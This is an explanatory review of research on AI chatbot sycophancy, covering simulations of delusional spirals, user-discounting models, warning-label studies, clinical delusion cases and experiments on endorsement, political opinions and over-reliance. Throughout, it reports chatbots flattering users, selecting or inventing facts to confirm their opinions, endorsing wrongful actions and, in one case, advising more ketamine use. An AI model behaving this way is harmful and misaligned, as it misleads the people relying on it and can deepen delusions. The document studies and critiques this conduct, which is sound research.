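2. The bot looks up two facts, such as two news stories. Each fact has a 3/5 chance of supporting the true answer and a 2/5 chance of supporting the false one.
3. The bot reports one fact. With probability π, the sycophancy rate, it gives whichever report will most strengthen the opinion the user has just stated, and makes one up if necessary. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
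4. The user updates by Bayes' rule.

The bot only validates each opinion the user expresses, and has no goal of persuading anyone that vaccines are dangerous. A "naive" user assumes the bot is always impartial. A "catastrophic delusional spiral" occurs if the user becomes at least 99% confident of the false answer within 100 rounds.

The simulations rest on simple arithmetic. An alarming report has probability 3/5 if vaccines are dangerous and 2/5 if they are safe, so each one multiplies the odds of "dangerous" by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. Each reassuring report divides them by 1.5. When the user has heard 12 more alarming reports than reassuring ones, the odds are

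1.5¹² ≈ 130 to 1,

or 99.2%. A lead of 11 gives only 98.9%, so 12 is the number needed for a spiral.

With an impartial bot, 40% of reports are alarming, and the user's belief tends to move towards the truth. A few users can still reach the wrong conclusion by chance. The probability that alarming reports ever outnumber the others by 12 is (2/3)¹², or about 0.8%.

One obvious remedy is to stop the bot from inventing facts. But a sycophantic bot can still choose which fact to report. When the user has said "dangerous", a bot that is always sycophantic can support that opinion unless both facts are reassuring. The probability that it can do so is

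1 − (3/5)² = 0.64,

so the user hears something alarming in 64% of these rounds instead of 40%, and every word of it is true.

When the user says "safe", the same bot gives an alarming report only if both facts are alarming, which happens in 16% of rounds. If the user's belief in the danger is at 50%, the two cases average out to 40%, the same as with an impartial bot, so the bot does no harm on average while the user is undecided. Once that belief passes about 71%, alarming reports become more common than reassuring ones, and the user tends to drift towards certainty. Three more alarming reports than reassuring ones are enough to take the user past that point, and this can easily happen by chance.

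Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. They also simulated an "informed" user, who knows that the bot may be sycophantic but not how often. This user at first considers every value of π equally likely, then revises its estimate of π along with its belief about vaccines. The table shows the sycophancy rates at which spirals were significantly more common than with an impartial bot.

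| | Bot can invent facts | Bot reports only true facts |
|---|---|---|
| Naive user | 0.1 and above | 0.1 and above |
| Informed user | 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.2 and above |

Naive users spiraled in half of all conversations when the bot was always sycophantic and could invent facts. Such a bot's reports depend only on the user's opinions, so the opinion the user happens to state first tends to decide the outcome. Limiting the bot to true facts made spirals less common but did not eliminate them. Naive users spiraled less often with a bot that invented facts at random, regardless of what the user had said, than with a sycophantic bot that could invent facts at the same rate, so false information accounts for only part of the problem.

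Informed users spiraled much less often. PPC Land, a marketing news site, notes that the chart for informed users only goes up to 0.015, compared with 0.6 for naive users, so at most about 1.5% of informed users spiraled at any sycophancy rate. When a bot was very sycophantic, they noticed that its reports matched their own opinions and stopped relying on it. Their confidence stayed near 50%, so they avoided the false belief but did not learn the truth. A moderately sycophantic bot was riskier because it was informative often enough to be worth believing. Informed users also spiraled more often with a bot that selected true facts than with one that invented them, probably because selection is harder to detect.

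These percentages are not forecasts, because the researchers chose the starting belief, the strength of each fact and the length of the conversation arbitrarily, though they report that other values leave the overall pattern unchanged. They take 50 to 70% as a rough sycophancy rate for real models, citing SycEval, the test whose results depended on details of wording. SycEval also measures how often models change an answer after an objection, not how often they choose facts to suit the user.

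### Whether users can allow for flattery

If people know that a chatbot tends to take their side, they can give its support less weight, as they might with a proud parent's praise. Conlon and Schwardmann make this argument formally in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. Suppose one person plans to invest $60 of a $100 bonus and another plans to invest $40. The AI estimates that $50 is best, but shifts its advice $5 towards each person's plan, recommending $55 to the first and $45 to the second. If both expect this shift, they can correct for it and recover the $50 estimate. If each then gives that estimate and their original plan equal weight, they invest $55 and $45. The gap between them shrinks from $20 to $10, even though the AI flattered both.

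In general,

change in the gap = *w* × [2(*β* − *b*) − *G*],

where *w* is the weight people give to the advice, *β* is the AI's actual shift, *b* is the shift they expect, and *G* is the original gap. In the example, this is 0.5 × [2(5 − 5) − 20] = −10. Sycophancy that people expect cancels out, however large it is. Only the unexpected part matters. If the AI shifted its advice by $15 while people expected $5, the gap would stay at $20, and a larger shift would widen it. Naive users who expected no shift from the original AI would end up $15 apart. They would still move closer together, but by less than users who saw through the flattery.

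The model fits Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which ordinary AI advice brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, especially among people who use AI at least weekly. The researchers suggest that regular users know what to expect and correct for it, but they did not observe this correction. The formula also allows another explanation. Regular users found the advice more useful, and giving it more weight (a higher *w*) would also bring their choices closer together.

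The reply works because every message in this model contains the AI's honest estimate, shifted by an amount that people can learn to expect. In the other two models, a sycophantic message may contain no honest estimate to recover. Batista and Griffiths' chatbot draws its examples from the user's own guess, and Chandra and colleagues' bot sometimes invents a fact without any sign that it is invented. The advice in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment was closer to their own model's assumption, since more than a third of the considerations the AI raised went against what the person favoured. Users can correct for an imbalance much more easily if they hear both sides, even unequally, than if they hear only one.

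The models also cover different lengths of time and measure different outcomes. Conlon and Schwardmann's users get one piece of advice, so a small error has no chance to grow. In a spiral, each reply affects what the user says next, which affects the following reply. Conlon and Schwardmann's formula describes the average user, while the simulations count extreme cases. Sycophantic advice quite possibly leaves most people no worse off but badly misleads a small number.

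Neither spiral model gives the user a source of information besides the chatbot. *Teacher Knows It Best* (2026) points out that people also form their views by talking to other people, some of whom disagree. The user with the wedding dilemma could phone the sister, whose account would not depend on what the user had told the chatbot. The models therefore apply best to people who discuss a subject only with a chatbot.

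Real users may not discount a chatbot's agreement enough, even when they are warned about it. Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, had 2,610 people discuss a conflict of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat their actions as reasonable and justified. Some saw a banner above the chat warning that the chatbot might agree with them even when they were wrong. They considered the chatbot slightly less objective (*d* = −0.11) and trusted it a little less (*d* = −0.11 to −0.18, depending on the kind of trust) than people who saw no banner. But they felt just as understood, and the warning did not significantly change how sure they were of being in the right (*d* = −0.08) or how willing they were to repair the relationship. A banner that only identified the chatbot as an AI had no detectable effect on any of these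 measures.

In the discounting model, people who learn that an adviser is more biased than they thought should discount its advice more. The banner slightly lowered participants' trust in the chatbot but did not measurably change their view of the conflict. Because the effect on trust was small, a large change in their views would have been surprising. The results are also compatible with a fall in certainty of up to about 0.2 standard deviations. Since everyone used the same sycophantic chatbot, the study cannot show how much people already discounted its agreement without a banner.

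### Reported cases of delusion

Reports of people who developed outlandish beliefs during long chatbot conversations prompted Chandra and colleagues' work. One was Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness. Within weeks of starting to talk to a chatbot, he was convinced the world was not real and he had to escape it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine, a drug that can distort the sense of reality. Another, Allan Brooks, believed he had made a major mathematical discovery. Both men eventually suspected that their chatbots were being sycophantic, but still grew more confident in their beliefs.

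Psychiatrists have begun to publish cases as well. Shah and Morrin (2026), in *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, describe a man in his 30s whose chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice. Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026), in *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, describe a 19-year-old who was already receiving treatment for psychosis when he began spending most evenings alone with an AI. Drugs or existing illness could explain why both men's delusions began, though the chatbots may have made the delusions harder to treat. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)* notes that "AI psychosis", the popular name for such episodes, is not a formal diagnosis. Much of the evidence comes from media reports.

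The most detailed evidence comes from 390,447 messages in the chat logs of 19 people. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to identify messages that endorsed a delusion, and it flagged 15.3% of the users' messages and 28.6% of the chatbots'. The paper then compared two statistical models of how earlier messages affect later ones. The model in which users and chatbots influenced each other fitted the logs much better than the one in which chatbots only echoed their users. A user's delusional message had a strong but brief effect on the chatbot. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and it became the larger of the two after about two more turns.

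These results show that delusional messages from chatbots helped predict later delusional messages from users, but not that the chatbots' messages caused the users'. A developing manic episode, for example, could make a user's messages more delusional over time whatever the chatbot wrote. The sample is also highly selective. According to *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), the logs came from people who reported harm from chatbots, and the researchers left out logs with no sign of delusion. The logs therefore cannot show how common such episodes are, or what would have happened to the same people without a chatbot.

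Mehta and colleagues found that the largest influence over whole conversations was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones. On average, this influence roughly tripled the odds that the chatbot's next message would endorse a delusion. Neither February model includes this effect, because the chatbots in both respond only to the user's latest opinion. A real chatbot also processes its own earlier replies, so once it has agreed with something, it may keep agreeing even if the user begins to doubt it.

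## What agreement does to judgements and decisions

Most people who ask a chatbot for advice are far from delusional. They want to know whether they treated a friend badly, or how much of a bonus to invest. The results of experiments on such questions seem to conflict. In some experiments, an agreeable AI made people more certain that they were right and less willing to apologise. In another, people who had talked to an agreeable AI moved away from their first inclination.

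### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues tested eleven models on Reddit posts about behaviour that the forum had condemned. The models endorsed the behaviour in 51% of cases. They also responded to 3,027 requests for advice on personal and social matters, and endorsed the user's action 48% more often than people, who did so in 39% of replies. In a third set of 6,560 statements about potentially harmful actions, such as copying a former supervisor's signature onto some work and submitting it, the models endorsed 47% of the actions.

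The article's headline figure is that AI affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This seems to be the average of the three results ((48 + 51 + 47)/3 ≈ 49). If so, it is a difference in percentage points, because a percentage increase can't be calculated from the forum's 0%. On the advice questions, the models would then have endorsed about 87% of actions, more than twice the human rate.

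These rates leave out replies that took no clear position. A typical model took a clear position on only 885 of the advice questions and 1,432 of the harmful actions. So it endorsed almost half of the harmful actions it took a position on, but only about a tenth of all the harmful actions in the set.

Users can easily miss this kind of endorsement. Stanford University (2026) reports that the models rarely told users directly that they were right, and tended to use neutral, academic-sounding language instead. One user asked about having misled a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The reply called this "unconventional" but attributed it to "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship". A reply can also affirm users while contradicting them. If someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the chatbot answers "You did what's right for you,"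 it has rejected the statement but supported the person, and a test of factual agreement would count the reply as disagreement.

How much more the models agree with users than people do also depends on which people they are compared with. Meng's letter to *Science*, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI* (2026), raised questions about the study's methods. Cheng and colleagues accepted in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI—Response*, that any single human baseline is imperfect. People use the same chatbot as an adviser, an editor and an outside opinion, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. The study's baseline came from strangers with no stake in the matter. Close friends might agree more than strangers out of loyalty, or less because they are franker, so comparing the models with friends could narrow or widen the gap.

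The eleven models included GPT-4o and the Llama-3 family, which are now old, so the exact rates are probably out of date. But the general tendency persists. All 102 models that Conlon and Schwardmann tested, including some from 2026, favoured the user's side on questions about economic choices and public policy.

### Endorsement compared with disapproval

In three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, Cheng and colleagues compared endorsing replies with disapproving ones. The first two experiments used four imagined conflicts adapted from the Reddit forum. Forum members had judged the person to be in the wrong, but participants did not know this. The third used participants' own conflicts, and its endorsing chatbot sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems did. In all three, participants used seven-point scales to rate how far they were in the right and how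 willing they were to apologise, try to improve the situation or change their own behaviour.

The table shows how much higher or lower the average ratings were after endorsement than after disapproval.

| Experiment | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | +2.04 points (+62%) | −1.45 points (−28%) |
| Imagined conflict, AI or human label (801 people) | +1.53 points (+43%) | −1.03 points (−21%) |
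| Real conflict, live chat (800 people) | +1.04 points (+25%) | −0.49 points (−10%) |

The points are a better guide than the percentages, which depend on how the scale is numbered. For an increase of 2.04 points to be 62%, people who read disapproval must have averaged about 3.3. On a scale numbered 0 to 6 instead of 1 to 7, their average would have been 2.3, and the same increase would have been 89%.

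The same calculation gives the other averages. For feeling in the right, people who got endorsement averaged between 5.1 and 5.3 in all three experiments, while people who got disapproval averaged 3.3, 3.6 and 4.2. So disapproval did less to change people's view that they were in the right when the quarrel was their own, perhaps because they knew things about it that the chatbot did not. For willingness to repair the relationship, people who got disapproval averaged about 5 each time, while people who got endorsement averaged 3.7, 3.9 and 4.4. People with a real relationship at stake may have wanted to repair it even when the chatbot took their side.

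Participants also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. After disapproval, 75% of the letters apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% after endorsement. Writing a letter is closer to behaviour than giving a rating is, although writing an apology for a study is easier than delivering one.

Endorsing replies were also less likely to mention the other person's point of view. This matters for reflective reasoning because a reply that says it is fair to skip the wedding, without considering the sister's side, gives users nothing to weigh against their first answer. But the experiments did not vary agreement and omission separately, so they can't show whether people became surer because the AI sided with them or because it left out the other person's view.

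It is also unclear how much of each difference came from endorsement and how much from disapproval, because no group got a neutral reply and none went without a reply. For example, if people would have averaged 5 for feeling in the right without any AI, most of each difference came from disapproval.

Disapproval is still a sensible comparison for the imagined conflicts. The forum had found the person at fault, so an honest adviser might well have objected, and participants who received endorsement didn't hear that objection. The comparison is weaker for the real conflicts, where nobody had established who was at fault. Some of those participants may have behaved well, and the disapproving chatbot would have given them bad advice.

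### Tone and AI labels made little difference

The first experiment also varied the tone of the replies. Half the participants read warm, human-like replies that used emotion, informal wording and a personal connection, while half read neutral, machine-like ones. Tone had no significant effect on how strongly people felt they were in the right or on their willingness to repair the relationship. It also did not significantly change the effect of endorsement on either rating.

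In the second experiment, all the replies were machine-like, but the researchers told some participants that the replies came from an AI and others that they came from another person. People who thought their reply came from an AI rated its quality lower and trusted it less. Moral trust, meaning belief in the adviser's integrity, differed most and was about one point lower. But the label made no significant difference to either judgement of the conflict, and endorsement affected people similarly under both labels. In the later experiment, warning banners likewise reduced trust slightly without measurably changing people's view of their conflict.

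People apparently do not need to think highly of an adviser to be swayed by its judgement. But endorsement had a larger effect on participants who considered the adviser more objective. Many participants also described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest". The user with the wedding dilemma might discount a friend's support as loyalty but treat the same support from a chatbot as impartial.

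Agreement therefore seems to affect people's judgement of a conflict much more than a warm tone does. But with only about 200 people in each of the four groups, either experiment could have missed a small effect of tone or labels. Both tested one written reply to an imagined conflict, and months of friendly conversation may affect people differently. Every reply also gave some kind of verdict, so the experiments provide little evidence about chatbots that leave the judgement to the user. Tone can also matter indirectly, since training a model to sound warm can make it agree more.

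### Political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje et al., 2025) reports three experiments on political views with 3,285 people. In the first, as described in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), 1,083 people had a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers instructed the chatbot to validate some participants' views on gun control and to question others'. They gave it no special instructions for a third group, and a control group talked to it about owning dogs and cats. Everyone rated their support for gun control, and their certainty, before and after the conversation.

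The second experiment used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third left out the chatbot that had been given no instructions, and compared versions that gave facts with versions that only validated people or disagreed with them. Across the experiments, sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones made them less so.

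However, the sycophantic chatbots had been explicitly instructed to validate people. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, Rathje and colleagues found no effect from standard models, and even the instructed chatbots changed attitudes only in some cases. The results therefore show that a chatbot can harden political opinions when someone sets it up to take the user's side, but they give little reason to think that an ordinary chatbot does so in one short conversation.

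The "overconfidence" in the title of Rathje and colleagues' paper refers to how participants rated themselves. Talking to a sycophantic chatbot led them to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy. Some of them may really be above average, but a rise across a whole group after a brief chat is unlikely to reflect a real improvement. Participants' certainty about political questions like these can't be compared with their accuracy, because the questions have no agreed correct answer.

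Participants considered the sycophantic chatbots unbiased and the disagreeable ones highly biased. This could make honest disagreement less effective, because users who think a chatbot is biased have an easy reason to dismiss its objections.

Other researchers have found less change in political views. Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, had 1,983 Democrats and Republicans each choose a political issue and write down their position. A chatbot then posed as a supporter of one of the two parties and either agreed or disagreed with them, for up to four exchanges. Participants' positions did not shift meaningfully in any condition, but their feelings about the parties did. For example, when the chatbot agreed with participants, the gap in warmth between their own party and the other was 11% smaller afterwards if it had posed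 as a supporter of the other party rather than their own. That difference was gone when the researchers surveyed participants again at least a month later.

The way Kim and colleagues measured positions may explain part of the contrast with Rathje and colleagues. They asked people to rate their agreement with a summary of their own statement. Most people presumably agreed strongly from the start, so an agreeable chatbot could not increase their agreement much. But a disagreeing chatbot could have reduced it considerably, and it did not do so either.

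In Naveed and Fain's 200-person experiment on policy questions, participants changed their opinion rating in about 37% of discussions, and their confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale. Neither result differed significantly between the objective chatbot, the ordinary one and the two sycophantic ones.

Confidence fell more often in discussions with the objective chatbot (13.9%) than in those with the ordinary (3.6%), mildly sycophantic (7.0%) or strongly sycophantic (9.7%) versions. Each version had roughly 150 discussions, so confidence fell in about 20 discussions with the objective chatbot and about 5 with the ordinary one. The overall difference between the four versions narrowly missed statistical significance after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested. If the finding holds, ordinary chatbots rarely make people less confident in their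 views on a policy, and instructing the chatbots to be more sycophantic does not make this rarer.

Revising more does not always improve the result. In another experiment by Naveed and Fain, 198 people wrote two emails, such as a complaint to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones, and revised them after feedback from one of the four chatbots. People who got objective feedback added an average of 15 words, compared with 7 for people who got mildly sycophantic feedback. But automated grading showed no significant difference in the quality of the final emails. The tasks may have been too easy for better feedback to make much difference.

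### Advice that brought people closer together

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* provides the strongest evidence against the fear that sycophancy makes people more extreme. In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten of 30 decision problems, most of which had real money at stake. They took the problems from an earlier study so that they could not pick ones that suited their argument.

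In one problem, participants had $3 and could send any part of it to a stranger. The researchers would double whatever they sent, but there was a 10% chance it would get lost. Participants first said whether they leaned towards sending little or nothing, or a substantial amount. For about a third of the problems, they then decided straight away. For the rest, they first talked for up to four minutes to an AI with either ordinary instructions or more sycophantic ones. A ready-made opening message, which they could edit, told the AI which way they leaned.

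The ordinary AI was clearly sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a consideration if it supported the participant's leaning, and on average it agreed with and flattered participants in all 30 problems. The question was whether this pushed people who leaned in opposite directions further apart. The researchers measured

change in the gap = effect of the chat on people leaning up − effect on people leaning down,

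where "up" means towards the larger amount, such as sending more money. The ordinary AI lowered the choices of people leaning up by 0.113 standard deviations and raised those of people leaning down by 0.103. The change was therefore

−0.113 − 0.103 ≈ −0.22 standard deviations.

Without a chat, the two groups were about 1.03 standard deviations apart, so talking to a sycophantic AI closed roughly a fifth of the gap. The estimate pointed towards convergence in 25 of the 30 problems. The clearest sign of divergence was in a question about how much people would pay for coffee.

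Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers, mostly in economics, psychology and computer science. Of these, 82.3% predicted that a sycophantic AI would push people further apart, and only 10% predicted convergence as large as Conlon and Schwardmann found. The survey first asked whether the AI would be sycophantic, which may have made respondents think more about that danger.

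The convergence is also somewhat smaller than it first appears. Three of the problems offered only two options, so people who were already going to choose one could not move further toward it, and almost any influence on them, including random noise, would look like convergence. When the researchers replaced these choices with participants' certainty about which option was best, the estimated convergence fell from about 0.2 to 0.13 standard deviations.

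With the more sycophantic AI, the gap was almost the same as with no chat (−0.03 standard deviations), so the extra sycophancy removed nearly all the convergence. But this AI did not drive people apart on average, even though it was instructed to help them feel confident in their leaning.

People's decisions can converge without getting better. On problems with a correct answer, such as working out a tax bill, the ordinary AI reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. But there is no correct amount to give to a stranger. A generous person and a thrifty one may have good reasons to differ, and an AI that moves both towards the middle has not necessarily helped either. Participants also became more confident that they had made the best decision on both kinds of problem, but nobody can check whether the extra confidence was deserved when there was no correct answer.

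Convergence also does not prove that people reflected more. It was no greater in longer conversations or when the AI asked more questions, although one might expect it to be if the chat had helped people think the problem through. It was greater when the AI raised a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. Supportive arguments did not make the opposing ones more persuasive, which counts against the idea that people accept criticism more readily when it comes with praise. These patterns are correlations, because the researchers did not control what came up in each conversation. They suggest that people changed their choices mainly because they learned something, and that what the AI told them mattered more than how pleasantly it behaved.

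### Blame and perspective-taking

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that, in a test with 1,099 people, those who talked to a sycophantic AI once about a conflict did not blame the other person more than those who talked to a neutral one. They were also no less inclined to take the other person's perspective. The researchers had found that people who used a sycophantic AI for three weeks became less satisfied with their social lives, and the test examined one possible reason, that these people had come to resent those they discussed with the AI.

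Rivalry between schools of research probably doesn't explain why these results differ from Cheng and colleagues', because Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee worked on both studies. The studies differ mainly in the AI used for comparison. One used a neutral AI that presented several perspectives without taking a side, and the other used a disapproving AI that told people they had behaved badly.

The two studies also measured different things. The user with the wedding dilemma could become surer that staying away is justified while still accepting that the sister meant no harm and blaming her no more than before. Someone can also imagine the other side's view clearly and decide that it doesn't count for much.

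Some effects did appear when the sycophantic AI was compared with a neutral one. In the experiment with 391 people described earlier, participants rated the sycophantic AI higher for giving them confidence and clarity about what to do next (*d* = 0.39). In another, 592 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs. Those who used the sycophantic one felt more strongly that they had talked the matter through enough (*d* = 0.26). This effect is modest, but it matters for reflection because a user who feels finished with a problem has less reason to raise it with a friend, who might object.

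### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict in these findings comes from what agreeable AI was compared with. Its effects on personal judgements were largest when compared with a disapproving AI, and modest or too small to detect when compared with a neutral one. In the three-week study, likewise, people felt surer of their views with the sycophantic AI than with a challenging one, but not significantly surer than with a neutral one. A chatbot's agreement may therefore affect people largely because they don't hear an objection that would have made them reconsider. Similarly, in the 2-4-6 puzzle, the default chatbot's main effect was to keep people's confidence from falling when it should have fallen.

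The right comparison depends on what the chatbot replaces. If the user would otherwise have asked a frank friend, the disapproving AI is a reasonable stand-in for that friend. If the user would otherwise have brooded alone, the right comparison is no conversation, and an agreeable chatbot that mentions the sister's side even once might be an improvement.

However, the comparison can't explain everything. Rathje and colleagues' control group talked about pets, and no one challenged its political views. Standard models had no effect in that study, but chatbots told to validate people sometimes did. Conlon and Schwardmann also found that an ordinary AI and a more sycophantic one had different effects, so the strength of the sycophancy matters. But that strength doesn't explain the results for real conflicts, because the endorsing chatbot in that research was no more sycophantic than the commercial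 systems of the time.

The type of question probably matters too. Someone deciding how much to invest can learn a relevant fact from an AI, and that fact may move people with opposite leanings in the same direction. An AI asked about a quarrel usually has only one party's account, so it can't supply a missing fact, such as that the user's sister was in hospital. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral problems and others, but their moral problems concerned matters such as sharing money with strangers, where participants had done nothing they might need to defend. Someone who has already hurt another person may welcome agreement because it protects their self-image. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is involved, and name politics and conflicts between people as possible examples.

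The information in the replies may be the most important difference. More than a third of the considerations that the ordinary AI raised in the decision experiment went against the participant's leaning. Cheng and colleagues' endorsing replies tended to leave out the other person's perspective, and in Rathje and colleagues' third experiment, one-sided facts accounted for most of the hardening of opinions. These findings suggest that agreement does more harm when the reply leaves out the other side's reasons. A chatbot that tells the user they are right but also sets out the sister's case may do little damage, even if its tone is warm. None of these experiments tested this directly by keeping the verdict the same and varying only whether the reply included the other side's reasons.

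Rathje and colleagues found that sycophantic chatbots hardened political opinions, but neither Kim and colleagues nor Naveed and Fain found that agreement affected how far or how often people changed their views. Differences in the studies' instructions and measurements are large enough to explain the conflicting results, though no one has shown that they do. The evidence on self-image is also mixed, since people in the three-week study did not rate themselves significantly further above average with a sycophantic AI than with a neutral one (*d* = 0.06).

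Researchers also disagree about how worried to be. Cheng and colleagues consider sycophancy a risk to society and want regulators to be able to require tests for it before a model is released. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that current AI advice tends to improve judgement. Cheng and colleagues studied quarrels but did not compare AI users with people who went without AI. Conlon and Schwardmann made that comparison, but in situations other than quarrels. An experiment that gave only some people an ordinary chatbot after a real quarrel, and then recorded who apologised, would test both claims in the same situation.

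## Accepting AI answers without checking them

If the user with the wedding dilemma asks a chatbot whether staying away is fair, nobody can score the reply. Questions of fact and logic have right answers, so researchers can count how often people accept a wrong reply and how often they reject a right one:

over-reliance rate = wrong AI answers accepted / all wrong AI answers

under-reliance rate = right AI answers rejected / all right AI answers.

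A high acceptance rate alone doesn't establish either. Suppose an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two users each accept 90 of its answers.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 0% |
| Second user | 80 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 100% | 11% |

Researchers have to know which answers are wrong to distinguish a user who accepts only the good ones from a user who also accepts every mistake, so they often plant the mistakes themselves.

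### Experiments with planted mistakes

Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people, who gave 9,593 answers. Participants worked through seven questions like those in the Cognitive Reflection Test, where the answer that first comes to mind is wrong. Those with AI access could choose to open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. A hidden prompt made the model give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each question, with a short explanation.

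The first experiment took place in a university laboratory with 359 people, a third of whom had no AI.

| Condition | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI gives the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI gives the wrong answer | 31.5% |

These figures include the nearly half of questions on which people with access to the chat never opened it. When they did open it, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones, which gives an under-reliance rate of about 7% and an over-reliance rate of about 80%.

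An over-reliance rate of 80% does not mean that the AI led people astray four times out of five. The planted mistakes were tempting answers, and people without AI got more than half of the questions wrong by themselves. A faulty AI lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points, and people consulted it on 52.8% of the questions. If it affected only those questions, it cost people a right answer on about

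14.3 / 52.8 ≈ 27%

of them. In most of the other cases where people followed the faulty AI, they would probably have been wrong anyway. Someone who already had "ten cents" in mind got the same answer from the AI, along with an explanation of why it was right. That is close to what a sycophantic chatbot does when it endorses a user's first thought, and it removes the same occasion for a second look.

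Access to the AI also raised people's overall confidence in their answers from 65.3 to 77.0 on a 100-point scale. Some of this increase was justified, since the AI was right about half the time and average accuracy was about 51% with access, compared with 46% without. But confidence rose by roughly twice as many points as accuracy, and people who happened to get more faulty answers were not significantly less confident. In the third experiment, people rated their confidence after every question, and these ratings were about the same whether the AI was right or wrong.

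In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per question. On questions without AI, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. People who consulted the AI were no more likely to follow its mistakes with the limit (72.3%) than without it (74.6%). Under time pressure, people who used the AI at least twice got 71.3% of questions right when it was right and 12.1% when it was wrong, compared with 34.0% for those who hardly used it. A reliable AI can therefore more than make up for a lack of time, but a faulty one lowers accuracy further.

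In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and found out after every question whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the faulty answers they consulted, compared with 20.0% in the control group. They also followed slightly more of the right answers, so they had become better at telling right answers from faulty ones, not just more suspicious. Even so, they got 45.5% of questions right with a faulty AI, compared with 64.2% when they had no AI. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which showed people that the AI could be wrong.

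People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its mistakes, but they rated their trust after the task, so a good experience with the AI may have raised it. In the pooled data, people who scored higher on a short test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, followed fewer mistakes. Intelligence did not predict following in the second experiment, but that analysis did not separate right advice, which intelligent people should follow, from wrong advice, which they should reject. People who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition, also followed fewer mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) similarly reports that, among the traits in its scale of susceptibility to persuasion, low need for cognition had the clearest link to being persuaded.

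### What an accepted answer reveals about thinking

Shaw and Nave interpret these results as evidence of cognitive surrender rather than cognitive offloading, in which people keep judging the AI's answers. When people consulted the AI and it was wrong, the researchers counted following its answer as surrender (73.2% of cases) and rejecting it and answering correctly as offloading (19.7%). In the remaining 7.1%, people rejected the AI's answer but gave another wrong one.

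These labels are based on people's answers, whereas the definitions concern how people think. Someone may read the AI's explanation carefully, try to check it and still be convinced, which is more likely because the planted mistakes were the kind a casual check would miss. That person would be labelled as surrendering. Someone who solves the puzzle first, opens the chat out of curiosity and ignores the wrong reply would be labelled as offloading, despite having handed over nothing. The labels also can't be used when the AI is right, because people who copy its answer blindly and people who verify it give the same answer.

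The pooled analysis reports that a time limit increased surrender relative to offloading. The share of cases labelled offloading fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, while the share in which people followed the AI rose by only about 4 points. Most of the cases that were no longer offloading moved to the third category, in which people rejected the AI and were still wrong. Time pressure therefore made people worse at finding the right answer but only slightly more willing to accept a wrong one from the AI.

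The effect of money and feedback is better evidence of low scrutiny. People who received both were given the same puzzles and the same kind of AI as the control group, but rejected the AI's mistakes 22 percentage points more often. Many people in the control group could therefore probably have caught a mistake they accepted, which suggests the unused ability that surrender implies. But the feedback also gave people a reason to doubt the AI, so some of the difference may come from better information rather than greater effort.

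A more direct test would record what people do between reading a reply and answering. For example, Shaw and Nave expect people who surrender to give shorter justifications. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) already uses the concept of surrender to explain why generative AI reduced what students retained but calculators did not. It too infers how people thought from how they performed.

### When accepting answers pays

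Accepting answers without much thought can be a sensible policy. Shaw and Nave say that surrender is not inherently irrational, and in Knowledge at Wharton's *Is AI Changing How We Make Decisions?*, Shaw remarks that "turning off thought can be a good thing". Their data allow an estimate of how reliable an AI would have to be for this to pay. Let *p* be the share of questions on which the AI is right. If people behaved as they did in the first experiment, access to the AI would leave average accuracy unchanged when

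*p* × 71.0 + (1 − *p*) × 31.5 = 45.8,

which gives *p* = 14.3/39.5, or about 36%. An AI that was right more often than that would raise accuracy. If it was right 90% of the time, people would answer about 67% of questions correctly instead of 46%, even though they would still accept four out of five of the mistakes they saw. Scrutiny can therefore be poor while results improve.

The break-even point depends on how well people do alone. It rises to about 53% when the same equation is applied to the group with money and feedback (using 81.0, 45.5 and 64.2). People who think harder get more answers right on their own, so they have more right answers to lose. The calculation also assumes that people would use a very reliable AI the same way they used one that was wrong half the time, which is unlikely if they notice the difference.

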